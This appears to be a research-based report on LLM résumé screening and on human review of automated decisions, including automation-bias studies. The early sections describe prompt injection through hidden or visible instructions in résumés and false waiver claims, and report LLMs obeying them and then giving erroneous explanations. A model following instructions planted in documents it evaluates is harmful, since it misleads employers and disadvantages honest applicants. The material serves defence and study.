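Some of that decline is simple arithmetic. Suppose k of ten equally good applicants add the text, and it always lifts them above the others. They then share places 1 to k, with an average place of (k + 1)/2, compared with 5.5 if nobody had added anything. Their average gain is

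5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

This is 4.5 places for a single applicant, 1 place when eight do it and zero when all ten do.

Widespread use can still harm applicants who don't add the text. In the same calculation, they fall by an average of k/2 places when k applicants add it. If eight of the ten add it, those eight gain one place each on average, and the other two fall by four. The limit on gains applies only to rankings. The hypothetical employer interviews everyone whose score reaches a threshold, so all the manipulated résumés could pass.

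Baxi and colleagues also ranked five candidates with ten years' experience against five with five years', and concluded that manipulation is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. DeepSeek was an exception when the added text was an instruction. A less experienced candidate with that text rose 6.5 places on average, enough to overtake most or all of the more experienced ones. These results come from one job and two older models, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the size of the effect in current systems.

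### Separating evidence from instructions

A language model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé as one stream of text. One defense, separation, is to tell the model which part came from the applicant and to treat that part only as evidence. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared separation with filters that remove hidden text and suspicious phrases. The filters still let 16.7% of attacks succeed, while separation stopped them all. But separation was bound to succeed because the study used a simulated screener programmed never to follow instructions inside the marked section, whereas real models sometimes follow them.

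Barach's detectors missed four of 72 manipulated résumés. All four contained reworded instructions in visible text. To avoid these detectors, an applicant had to leave the instruction where a recruiter could read it, so human review could catch what the software missed in this case.

Roy and colleagues tested separation on the four real models they had checked for name and order effects in their November 2026 audit. They took a subset of the audit's résumés, which covered 14 jobs, and added instructions to shortlist the candidate, false claims that someone had waived a requirement, or requests to apply a looser standard. They then tried warning the model that the résumé was not a source of instructions, marking where the résumé began and ended, and replacing its spaces with a symbol to show throughout which text came from the résumé.

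Roy and colleagues report that compliance with instructions in résumés fell from about 96% to below 6% with such controls, but the improvement varied by model. A warning combined with the symbols greatly reduced compliance by MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the instructions even with both.

The audit also tested whether models would shortlist a candidate at the request of a staff member who lacked the authority to waive a requirement. They complied 65% of the time. Stating who could authorise exceptions reduced this to 6%, and also marking the staff member's request reduced it to about 1%. Roy and colleagues point out that the surrounding software still has to verify who is asking and enforce the permissions.

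A successful manipulation can also introduce errors into the model's explanation. In all 93 cases where an attempt by an applicant or staff member reversed the decision, the new explanation contained an error or contradiction that the original did not. For example, an applicant might be described as meeting a requirement they had failed. A recruiter who checks the explanation but not the résumé could easily approve the wrong person.

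Tests for manipulation reveal little about fairness between groups, and vice versa. Roy and colleagues tested caste-associated surnames and also compared first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups. They found no significant differences between the first-name groups for MiniMax, DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. MiniMax and DeepSeek could therefore have passed a first-name test even though they often followed instructions that applicants had put in their résumés. GPT-OSS did well on both fairness and manipulation, while Nemotron did badly on both, with 29 significant differences between name groups.

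Roy and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, or applicants who list skills in hidden text. Separation can't stop those skills from counting, because the model is supposed to treat skills as evidence. Giving the model only the text visible on the page would remove that advantage, but the employer would still have to check visible claims against references, certificates or a work test.

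Defences can also hurt honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone trying to cheat, the share of unmanipulated candidates it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. When they also trained the model to recognise instructions inserted into résumés, the share fell to 26.8%. Testers should therefore measure how a defence affects ordinary résumés as well as manipulated ones.

### Where self-presentation ends

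Applicants and recruiters disagree about whether these tricks are dishonest. In The Star, Fame Razak, a consultant who put a prompt in his résumé, argues that applicants may use AI if recruiters do. Natalie Park, a recruiter, rejects anyone whose résumé contains hidden text because she wants candidates to present themselves honestly. Taylor says some managers consider the trick brilliant and others consider it deceitful.

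Whether text is true doesn't determine whether it is manipulation. Zhang and colleagues counted deliberately hidden job-related text as manipulation without knowing whether it was accurate. Some of those applicants may have had the skills they listed in hidden text, and feared that software would reject them for not using the exact words in the advertisement. Calling oneself exceptionally well qualified in text that everyone can read is ordinary boasting, and if it moves an applicant up four places, the employer should fix the screener.

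Leaving information out is a different tactic. *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* (Sandle, 2026) reports survey data suggesting that candidates use AI to remove signs of age and seniority because they fear the judgement of both people and software. An applicant who leaves out a graduation date withholds it from both the recruiter and the model.

The most practical rule is probably that applicants may not show software anything a human reader can't see. An employer can enforce that rule without judging anyone's motives, by scoring every résumé on its visible text. Automatically rejecting everyone a detector flags would be much harsher. In the validation sample, Zhang and colleagues' first detector flagged 793 résumés, and about 110 of those applicants had probably done nothing wrong.

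## How does a case reach a human reviewer, and what can the reviewer do?

An employer that doesn't want to reject applicants solely because a detector flagged their résumés can have a recruiter look at each flagged résumé. Cases can also reach a reviewer in other ways, and the choice of route matters because reviewers can't correct errors in cases they never see.

| Design | What a person sees | Errors that never reach a person |
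|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Every recommendation | None, though the reviewer may not notice them |
| Deferral of uncertain cases | Cases where the model's confidence is low | Errors the model makes with high confidence |
| Independent second decision | Every case, with a further look when the two decisions differ | None, but errors that both make get no further look |
| Random sampling | A random share of decisions, usually afterwards | Errors outside the sample |
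| Review on appeal | Decisions that somebody challenges | Errors that nobody challenges, including those in a person's favour |

### How the designs differ

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate, because no decision can take effect without it. If decisions take effect by default, the person has a switch for stepping in. A gate puts every error in front of a reviewer but doesn't ensure that the reviewer examines the case. Baum and Laux argue that routinely approving everything isn't oversight, and that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better.

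The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes human review in Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed the notices without a proper review because managers set volume targets.

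With an independent second decision, two people assess the same case without seeing each other's answers. A model can replace one of them. For example, a caseworker assesses each benefit claim before seeing the model's recommendation, and a senior colleague reviews the claims on which they disagree. If the model and the caseworker both wrongly refuse a claim, the senior colleague never sees it. This design also saves little staff time, because a person still assesses every claim.

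Random sampling takes much less staff time. Suppose a benefits agency decides 8,000 claims automatically and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 160 errors. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of the decisions will see 400 claims and about eight of the errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate at between 1% and 4%, but it leaves about 152 claimants with wrong decisions. Baum and Laux point out that periodic review usually corrects future decisions, not the ones under review, unless the agency holds back a batch until someone has checked it. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the model's confidence is low.

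An appeal happens only if the person affected, or someone acting for them, files it. For example, US health insurers often require patients to get approval before a treatment, and patients can appeal a denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that in private Medicare plans, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. Of every 1,000 denials, insurers changed about 93 on appeal, and 885 were never appealed. These figures cover all denials, not just automated ones.

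The unchallenged denials probably include a smaller share of mistakes than the appealed ones, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But if a quarter of the unchallenged denials were wrong, there would be 221 uncorrected mistakes per 1,000 denials, more than twice the number that appeals corrected. The number of appeals is a poor guide to how well a system works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them.

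### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

The simplest way to choose cases for deferral is a confidence threshold. If a model gives a claimant a 70% chance of being eligible, its confidence in the answer "eligible" is 0.7. The agency sets a cost, c, for sending a claim to a person, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The expected cost of an automatic decision is 1 minus the confidence, so the agency should defer a claim when

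confidence < 1 − c

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the agency should defer every claim with a confidence below 0.9.

This rule ignores how good the reviewers are. In learning to defer, engineers use records of past human decisions to work out which cases people handle better than the model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out what such a system should minimise. With a review cost included, it is

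average of [ (1 − d) × model error + d × (reviewer error + c) ]

Here d is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best policy is to defer a case when the reviewer's chance of being right, minus c, is higher than the model's confidence.

Suppose c is 0.02. If the model is 70% confident about a claim but reviewers get only 60% of similar claims right, the model should decide it. If the model is 90% confident and reviewers get 97% right, perhaps because they can phone the claimant's employer, the claim should go to a reviewer. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 would wrongly send the first claim to a reviewer and leave the second to the model.

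Engineers can't easily train a model to minimise a count of errors, because a tiny change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to add "defer" to the list of possible answers. The model divides a total weight of 1 among "eligible", "ineligible" and "defer", and training minimises

−log(weight on the correct answer) − R × log(weight on "defer")

where R is 1 if the reviewer got that training case right and 0 if not. When the reviewer was wrong, only the first term remains, so training pushes the model towards the correct answer. When the reviewer was right, putting weight on "defer" also reduces the loss.

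They proved that minimising this loss leads to the best policy when reviews are free, provided the model is flexible enough. For a claim with a 70% chance of being eligible and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the ideal weights are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for "eligible", 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for "ineligible" and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest weight, so the claim goes to the reviewer.

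Training the model and the deferral rule together can also help a simple model. Mozannar and Sontag describe an example with two groups of cases, where an expert judges the larger group perfectly and the model can separate cases only with a single straight line. A model trained on both groups is likely to fit neither well. If the system learns to send the larger group to the expert, the model needs to fit only the smaller one.

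Learning to defer has practical limits. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis needs training cases with recorded expert decisions and doesn't allow for experts who change their behaviour or become unavailable. Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), three methods that deferred about 10% of all chest X-rays deferred between 38% and 48% of those from a rare class. In a separate experiment, people made more mistakes on whichever class dominated the deferred cases.

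### Why confidently wrong outputs escape

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors. If it decides 8,000 claims with 98% confidence, about 160 of those decisions will be wrong, and a threshold of 0.9 won't send any of them to a person. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would catch them, but reviewers would have to look at 8,000 more claims.

Many models are also overconfident, especially about cases unlike their training data. The confidence score comes from the same model and inputs as the answer, so a fault in the model or the inputs can affect both the score and the answer. If software misreads a date and creates a four-year gap in someone's employment, the model treats the record like any other with a long gap and may reject it with high confidence. Hidden text in a résumé can instead lift an applicant so far above the threshold that no recruiter checks the file.

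An organisation can catch some of these errors with deferral rules that don't depend on the model's confidence. EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert a person when a claimant's declared income conflicts with income records. Gaube and colleagues describe hiring software that transcribes video interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio leads to bad transcripts, particularly for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower applicants' scores. The hiring manager therefore gets a warning about poor audio or a high rate of transcription errors, whatever the score. A sharp drop in a résumé's score when hidden text is removed could also trigger a review.

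How well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones can matter as much as overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, probably because the second system's low scores more often corresponded to actual mistakes.

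### How many errors review removes

Suppose the benefits agency receives 10,000 claims. The system decides 8,000 by itself, with 160 errors, and sends the other 2,000 to reviewers with a recommendation for each. Of those recommendations, 400 are wrong. If the reviewers accepted every recommendation, the agency would make 560 errors.

The reviewers correct 60% of the 400 wrong recommendations, which removes 240 errors. They also reverse 5% of the 1,600 right ones, which adds 80. The agency therefore ends up with 560 − 240 + 80 = 400 errors, 29% fewer than without review. In general,

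errors removed = (correction rate × wrong recommendations) − (wrong reversal rate × right recommendations)

The table shows the total number of errors for other reviewers.

| Wrong recommendations corrected | 5% of right ones reversed | 10% reversed | 15% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 480 | 560 |
| 40% | 480 | 560 | 640 |
| 20% | 560 | 640 | 720 |

If 560 errors remain after review, it has achieved nothing, and if more remain, it has done harm. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so reversing 1% of the right ones adds as many errors as correcting 4% of the wrong ones removes. Even perfect reviewers would leave 160 errors, all in claims they never saw.

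The share of wrong recommendations among the cases under review is just as important. If the same reviewers reviewed all 10,000 claims, with the same rates of correction and wrong reversal, they would correct 336 of the 560 errors but add 472 new ones, raising the total to 696. In practice they would probably reverse fewer of the easy claims, but reviewing every case still isn't automatically safer than reviewing only the doubtful ones.

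A better model can also make the same review process less useful. If only 200 of the 2,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers with the same rates would correct 120 errors and introduce 90, a net gain of 30 correct decisions. An agency that upgrades its model should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again.

These totals treat all errors as equally serious. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment should count them separately and give wrongful refusals more weight. It should also check which errors reviewers correct, since a 60% correction rate is less reassuring if they miss the biggest ones. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 292 students were less likely to adjust recommendations with larger errors.

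### What reviewers need

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and posted it in May 2026. They divide successful review into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have the right information, notice the relevant parts and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. The EDPS paper lists similar conditions and adds that reviewers' intentions must fit their role.

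A reviewer probably benefits most from having information that the model lacks. A caseworker who sees only the fields the model used can reweigh them, but can't tell if one is false without the original documents or a way to contact the claimant. A reviewer's judgement can also become less independent over time. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive-care clinician who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions shape the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger.

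An agency can protect reviewers' independent judgement by having them record a decision before they see the system's recommendation. This takes longer, so the agency might do it only for a sample of cases or the most serious decisions.

Reviewers also need enough time. If a proper check of a claim takes 15 minutes, 2,000 claims require 500 hours. A team with 100 hours would have only three minutes per claim, so the agency would have to add staff, extend its deadlines or defer fewer cases. Deferring fewer cases would leave more errors in the automatic decisions, but it might still be better than rushing every review.

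A reviewer's accuracy can fall as the day goes on, but most learning-to-defer methods assume it stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual load. The paper's system tracks how many cases a person has handled and limits the total. It outperformed earlier methods in tests that simulated fatigue rather than measuring it in real reviewers.

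Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but be unable or reluctant to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that staff be able to override a system without harming their careers, which is hard to achieve if managers judge them by the number of cases they close.

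Feedback lets reviewers learn which of their decisions were wrong. A caseworker may hear about a wrongful refusal if the claimant appeals, but may never hear about a wrongful payment. Reviewers can also practise on past failures during training, which the EDPS says can reduce automation bias.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily make up for poor conditions. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

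### Measuring reviewers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check for the effective human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether staff have learned about automation bias. Or the auditor can test whether people detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. A team can satisfy every item on a checklist and still miss most errors. Testing is much more expensive than using a checklist, and its results may not carry over to another workplace or to the next version of the system.

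The most direct test is for the agency to plant claims with recommendations it knows are wrong among real ones and count how many the reviewers correct. It should also plant claims with recommendations it knows are right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted each threat, so the test also gives them practice.

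Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be higher than the true one. The agency also has to plant enough of them, since catching 60 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 69%.

Records of human review are more useful if they show where reviews fail as well as how often. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which people oversaw AI programming agents and the researchers planted defects in the code. One program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. To resolve the problem, participants had to notice the mismatch, correct the code and check the correction. Some ran a test that could reveal a defect but still didn't fix it. Participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

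Organisations often report the override rate because it is easy to calculate, but it is informative only alongside the system's error rate. According to EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the police could be correcting every mistake, but if it is wrong 20% of the time, they are missing at least three quarters of its mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI systems build and test, suggests comparing override and error rates, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

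A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. The reviewers in the worked example override 320 of 2,000 recommendations, or 16%, and 240 of those overrides are correct. Reviewers who reversed 320 recommendations at random would have the same override rate, but only about 64 of their overrides would be correct, and the agency's total errors would rise from 560 to 752.

To measure the quality of overrides, the agency can have experts re-examine a random sample of cases without knowing what the reviewer or the system decided. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, because an audit of overrides alone would miss all the errors that reviewers let through. In the worked example, 160 of the 1,680 accepted recommendations are wrong, so a random sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain about 19 errors.

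The agency can measure how consistent its reviewers are by giving the same claims to two of them separately and comparing their decisions. It has to allow for agreement by chance. If each reviewer approves 90% of claims at random, they will agree on 82%, so agreement of 91% is halfway between chance and perfect consistency. Low agreement suggests that the rules are unclear or the cases are hard. High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because both may be accepting the same bad recommendations.

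Time per case can reveal reviews that were too short for the reviewer to have read the file. If reading a file takes at least five minutes and the median approval takes 20 seconds, at least half of approvals are made without a full reading. A longer time is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, since they may have left it open while doing something else. The agency should also compare approvals with overrides. If only overrides require a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for reasons in both cases.

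## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Researchers have given radiologists, physicians and nurses deliberately wrong recommendations to see how many they would catch. They caught between about a fifth and about two thirds, depending on who the reviewers were and what they could see. Field studies have also had mixed results. Most bail judges in one study did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while child-welfare workers in another were less likely to follow risk scores that a software fault had distorted.

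### Automation bias and its opposite

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for more tests because software marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

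The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. This adds new errors, whereas automation bias leaves the system's own errors in place. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where an expert could in principle work out the right answer. They have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, such as predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested, where even the best predictor is often wrong.

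The same group of reviewers can accept too many wrong recommendations and reject too many right ones. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 health workers, 59 of them nurses, each reviewed 21 fictional cases. Each case came with a recommendation written by a language model, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, even though they learned after each case whether they had chosen correctly.

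Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. An organisation therefore can't tell how well its reviewers perform by asking how much they trust the system.

Review at these rates adds more errors than it removes unless more than about a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. Of the benefits agency's 2,000 deferred claims, 400 came with a wrong recommendation. The reviewers would correct 200 of those but wrongly reverse about 264 of the 1,600 right ones, raising the number of errors from 400 to about 464. People would probably reject fewer recommendations from a more accurate system, so the real result might be better. The study was also a small pilot with an online panel, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

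### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every scan. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

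| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked its radiologists only on ordinary cases would learn little about who could catch a mistake. If the system was usually right, the hospital might not notice the problem at all. With wrong suggestions on 5% of scans, an inexperienced radiologist with these rates would choose the right category 76.7% of the time, only three percentage points less than with a perfect system.

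The experiment is probably better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. It had only five very experienced readers, and nobody read the scans without suggestions, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. A real product would also be unlikely to get 30% of its suggestions wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

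In a pilot study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten people read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers tracked their eye movements and analysed 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The readers caught a median of 71% of those 14 cancers without the tool and 39% with it. They also looked at these scans slightly less intently with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

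On healthy scans that the tool had wrongly marked, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. One possible reason is that a mark gives the reader a specific place to check, which is lacking when the tool misses a cancer. A hospital that wants to rely on its radiologists to correct the tool should therefore probably worry more about missed cancers than about false alarms.

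Less experienced readers of medical scans can still be misled by an AI's false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

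A crossover experiment on knee injuries had more encouraging results. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed the same 200 MRI scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. The AI was right in about 91% of the readings, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis about two thirds of the time. But if a clinician had diagnosed a scan correctly without AI and the AI got it wrong, the clinician switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. These switches happened 132 times in 8,000 readings and accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI. In interviews after the test, every clinician denied that the AI had misled them.

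Several features of the knee experiment could explain why its clinicians did better than the mammogram readers. The researchers had shown the knee clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system completely. The screen also displayed the patient's medical history and how accurate the AI had been at that level of confidence. The AI was more accurate, and the task may have been easier. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

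### Physicians and wrong advice from a language model

Radiologists see every suggestion their system makes, but a physician can choose whether to consult a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. The researchers chose half of the physicians at random and inserted errors into the advice available to them for three of the six patients.

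Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

These scores average all six patients, including the three for whom both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those by about 28 points. Both groups received chatbot advice, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

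In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused fictional patients' breathing problems. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

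A biased prediction therefore did about four times as much harm as a standard prediction did good. If a hospital's model gave biased predictions for more than about 20% of patients and standard predictions for the rest, clinicians would be better off without it. An average over all patients could also hide harm to a group that received most of the biased predictions.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. Much of its advantage disappeared when physicians made the final decision, although a score on written cases doesn't show that the model could have treated patients safely.

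### Résumé screening with a biased system

In the medical experiments, a skilled enough reviewer could in principle have found each error. Errors are much harder to find when each recommendation looks reasonable on its own and the fault appears only in the pattern across them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *No Thoughts Just AI*, using 528 people in the US and 1,526 hiring scenarios.

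Participants read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the participant's group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so participants had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. They did this once without AI and then three more times with simulated AI recommendations, which were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models.

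The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely in favour of white candidates | 100% | 90% |
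| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still favoured the AI's preferred group about 90% of the time. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, where participants followed severe bias about 85% of the time. The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. For high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI was severely biased against white candidates than when there was no AI.

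The participants weren't necessarily careless. The candidates were equally qualified, so using the recommendation to break a tie did no obvious harm in any single scenario. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, which was not enough to reveal a pattern that a fairness audit would have shown immediately.

Real recruiters might follow a biased system less closely when some candidates are clearly better than others. Many of the online participants had little hiring experience, and the AI was simulated. Wilson and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15% of scenarios in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, so the results leave out some of the least attentive reviews.

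### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Judges who set bail have more at stake than reviewers in laboratory studies, usually have more relevant experience, and can see and question the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' decisions with the recommendations of an algorithm they could override. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

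To reach this result, the researchers had to account for missing outcomes. A court never learns whether a detained defendant would have missed a hearing or been arrested again, just as a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. A judge who detains many people could see a low rate of misconduct among those released without being good at telling who is dangerous.

Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods for this problem. Such methods typically rely on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and 14%, 16% and 18% of those released later miss court or are rearrested. If the trend continues, the rate for a judge who released everyone would be 20%.

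That estimate lets us calculate how many detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released. Among 1,000 defendants, about 200 would do so if everyone went free. The strictest judge releases 700, of whom 98 (14%) miss court or are rearrested. The other 102 must be among the 300 the judge detained, a rate of 34%.

A researcher can repeat the calculation for each risk score, then estimate what would have happened if the court had released the 700 defendants with the lowest scores. If only 84 of them would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge did worse than the algorithm while detaining the same number of people. This estimate depends on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, and on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient real judge.

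Differences between judges matter more for policy than their average performance. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacks and are less likely to overreact to prominent events. For example, after a released defendant commits a notorious crime, a judge might detain the next few people regardless of their risk. Banning all overrides would prevent the worse judges from adding errors, but also the better ones from correcting the algorithm's. A court could instead measure the quality of each judge's overrides, although it would need many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck.

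A recommendation can also influence a judge apart from the information it contains. The economist Alex Albright found that bail judges became more lenient when an algorithm explicitly recommended leniency. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation.

Judges may also apply their discretion unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These overrides contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the courts adopted the tool. An audit of the scores alone would not have detected the unequal overrides.

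### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

The best field evidence that people can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that summarises hundreds of pieces of administrative data in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

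The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros. As a result, the calculation could omit a parent's past involvement with the welfare system, and the worker would see the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions when the displayed score was right with their decisions when it was wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when departing from one required a supervisor's approval.

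De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether the tool had affected decisions at all, because a worker who ignored every score would also appear to resist incorrect ones. Decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so the workers were using the scores, though not following them blindly.

The workers had a major advantage over the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. They had heard the details of the call, and they could open the administrative records that the tool was supposed to summarise. If the tool wrongly counted a family's previous cases as zero, the worker could still see those cases. Workers didn't need to realise that the score was wrong, because someone who weighed the call and the records properly would often reach a different conclusion from the faulty score.

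Because most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so, the study provides less evidence about large errors. Some of the mismatches arose because information about a family changed later, not because of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured the errors against the recalculated score, and a decision that agrees with that score isn't necessarily best for the child. The tool had no significant effect on racial or socioeconomic disparities at the level they examined.

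### Why some reviewers succeed

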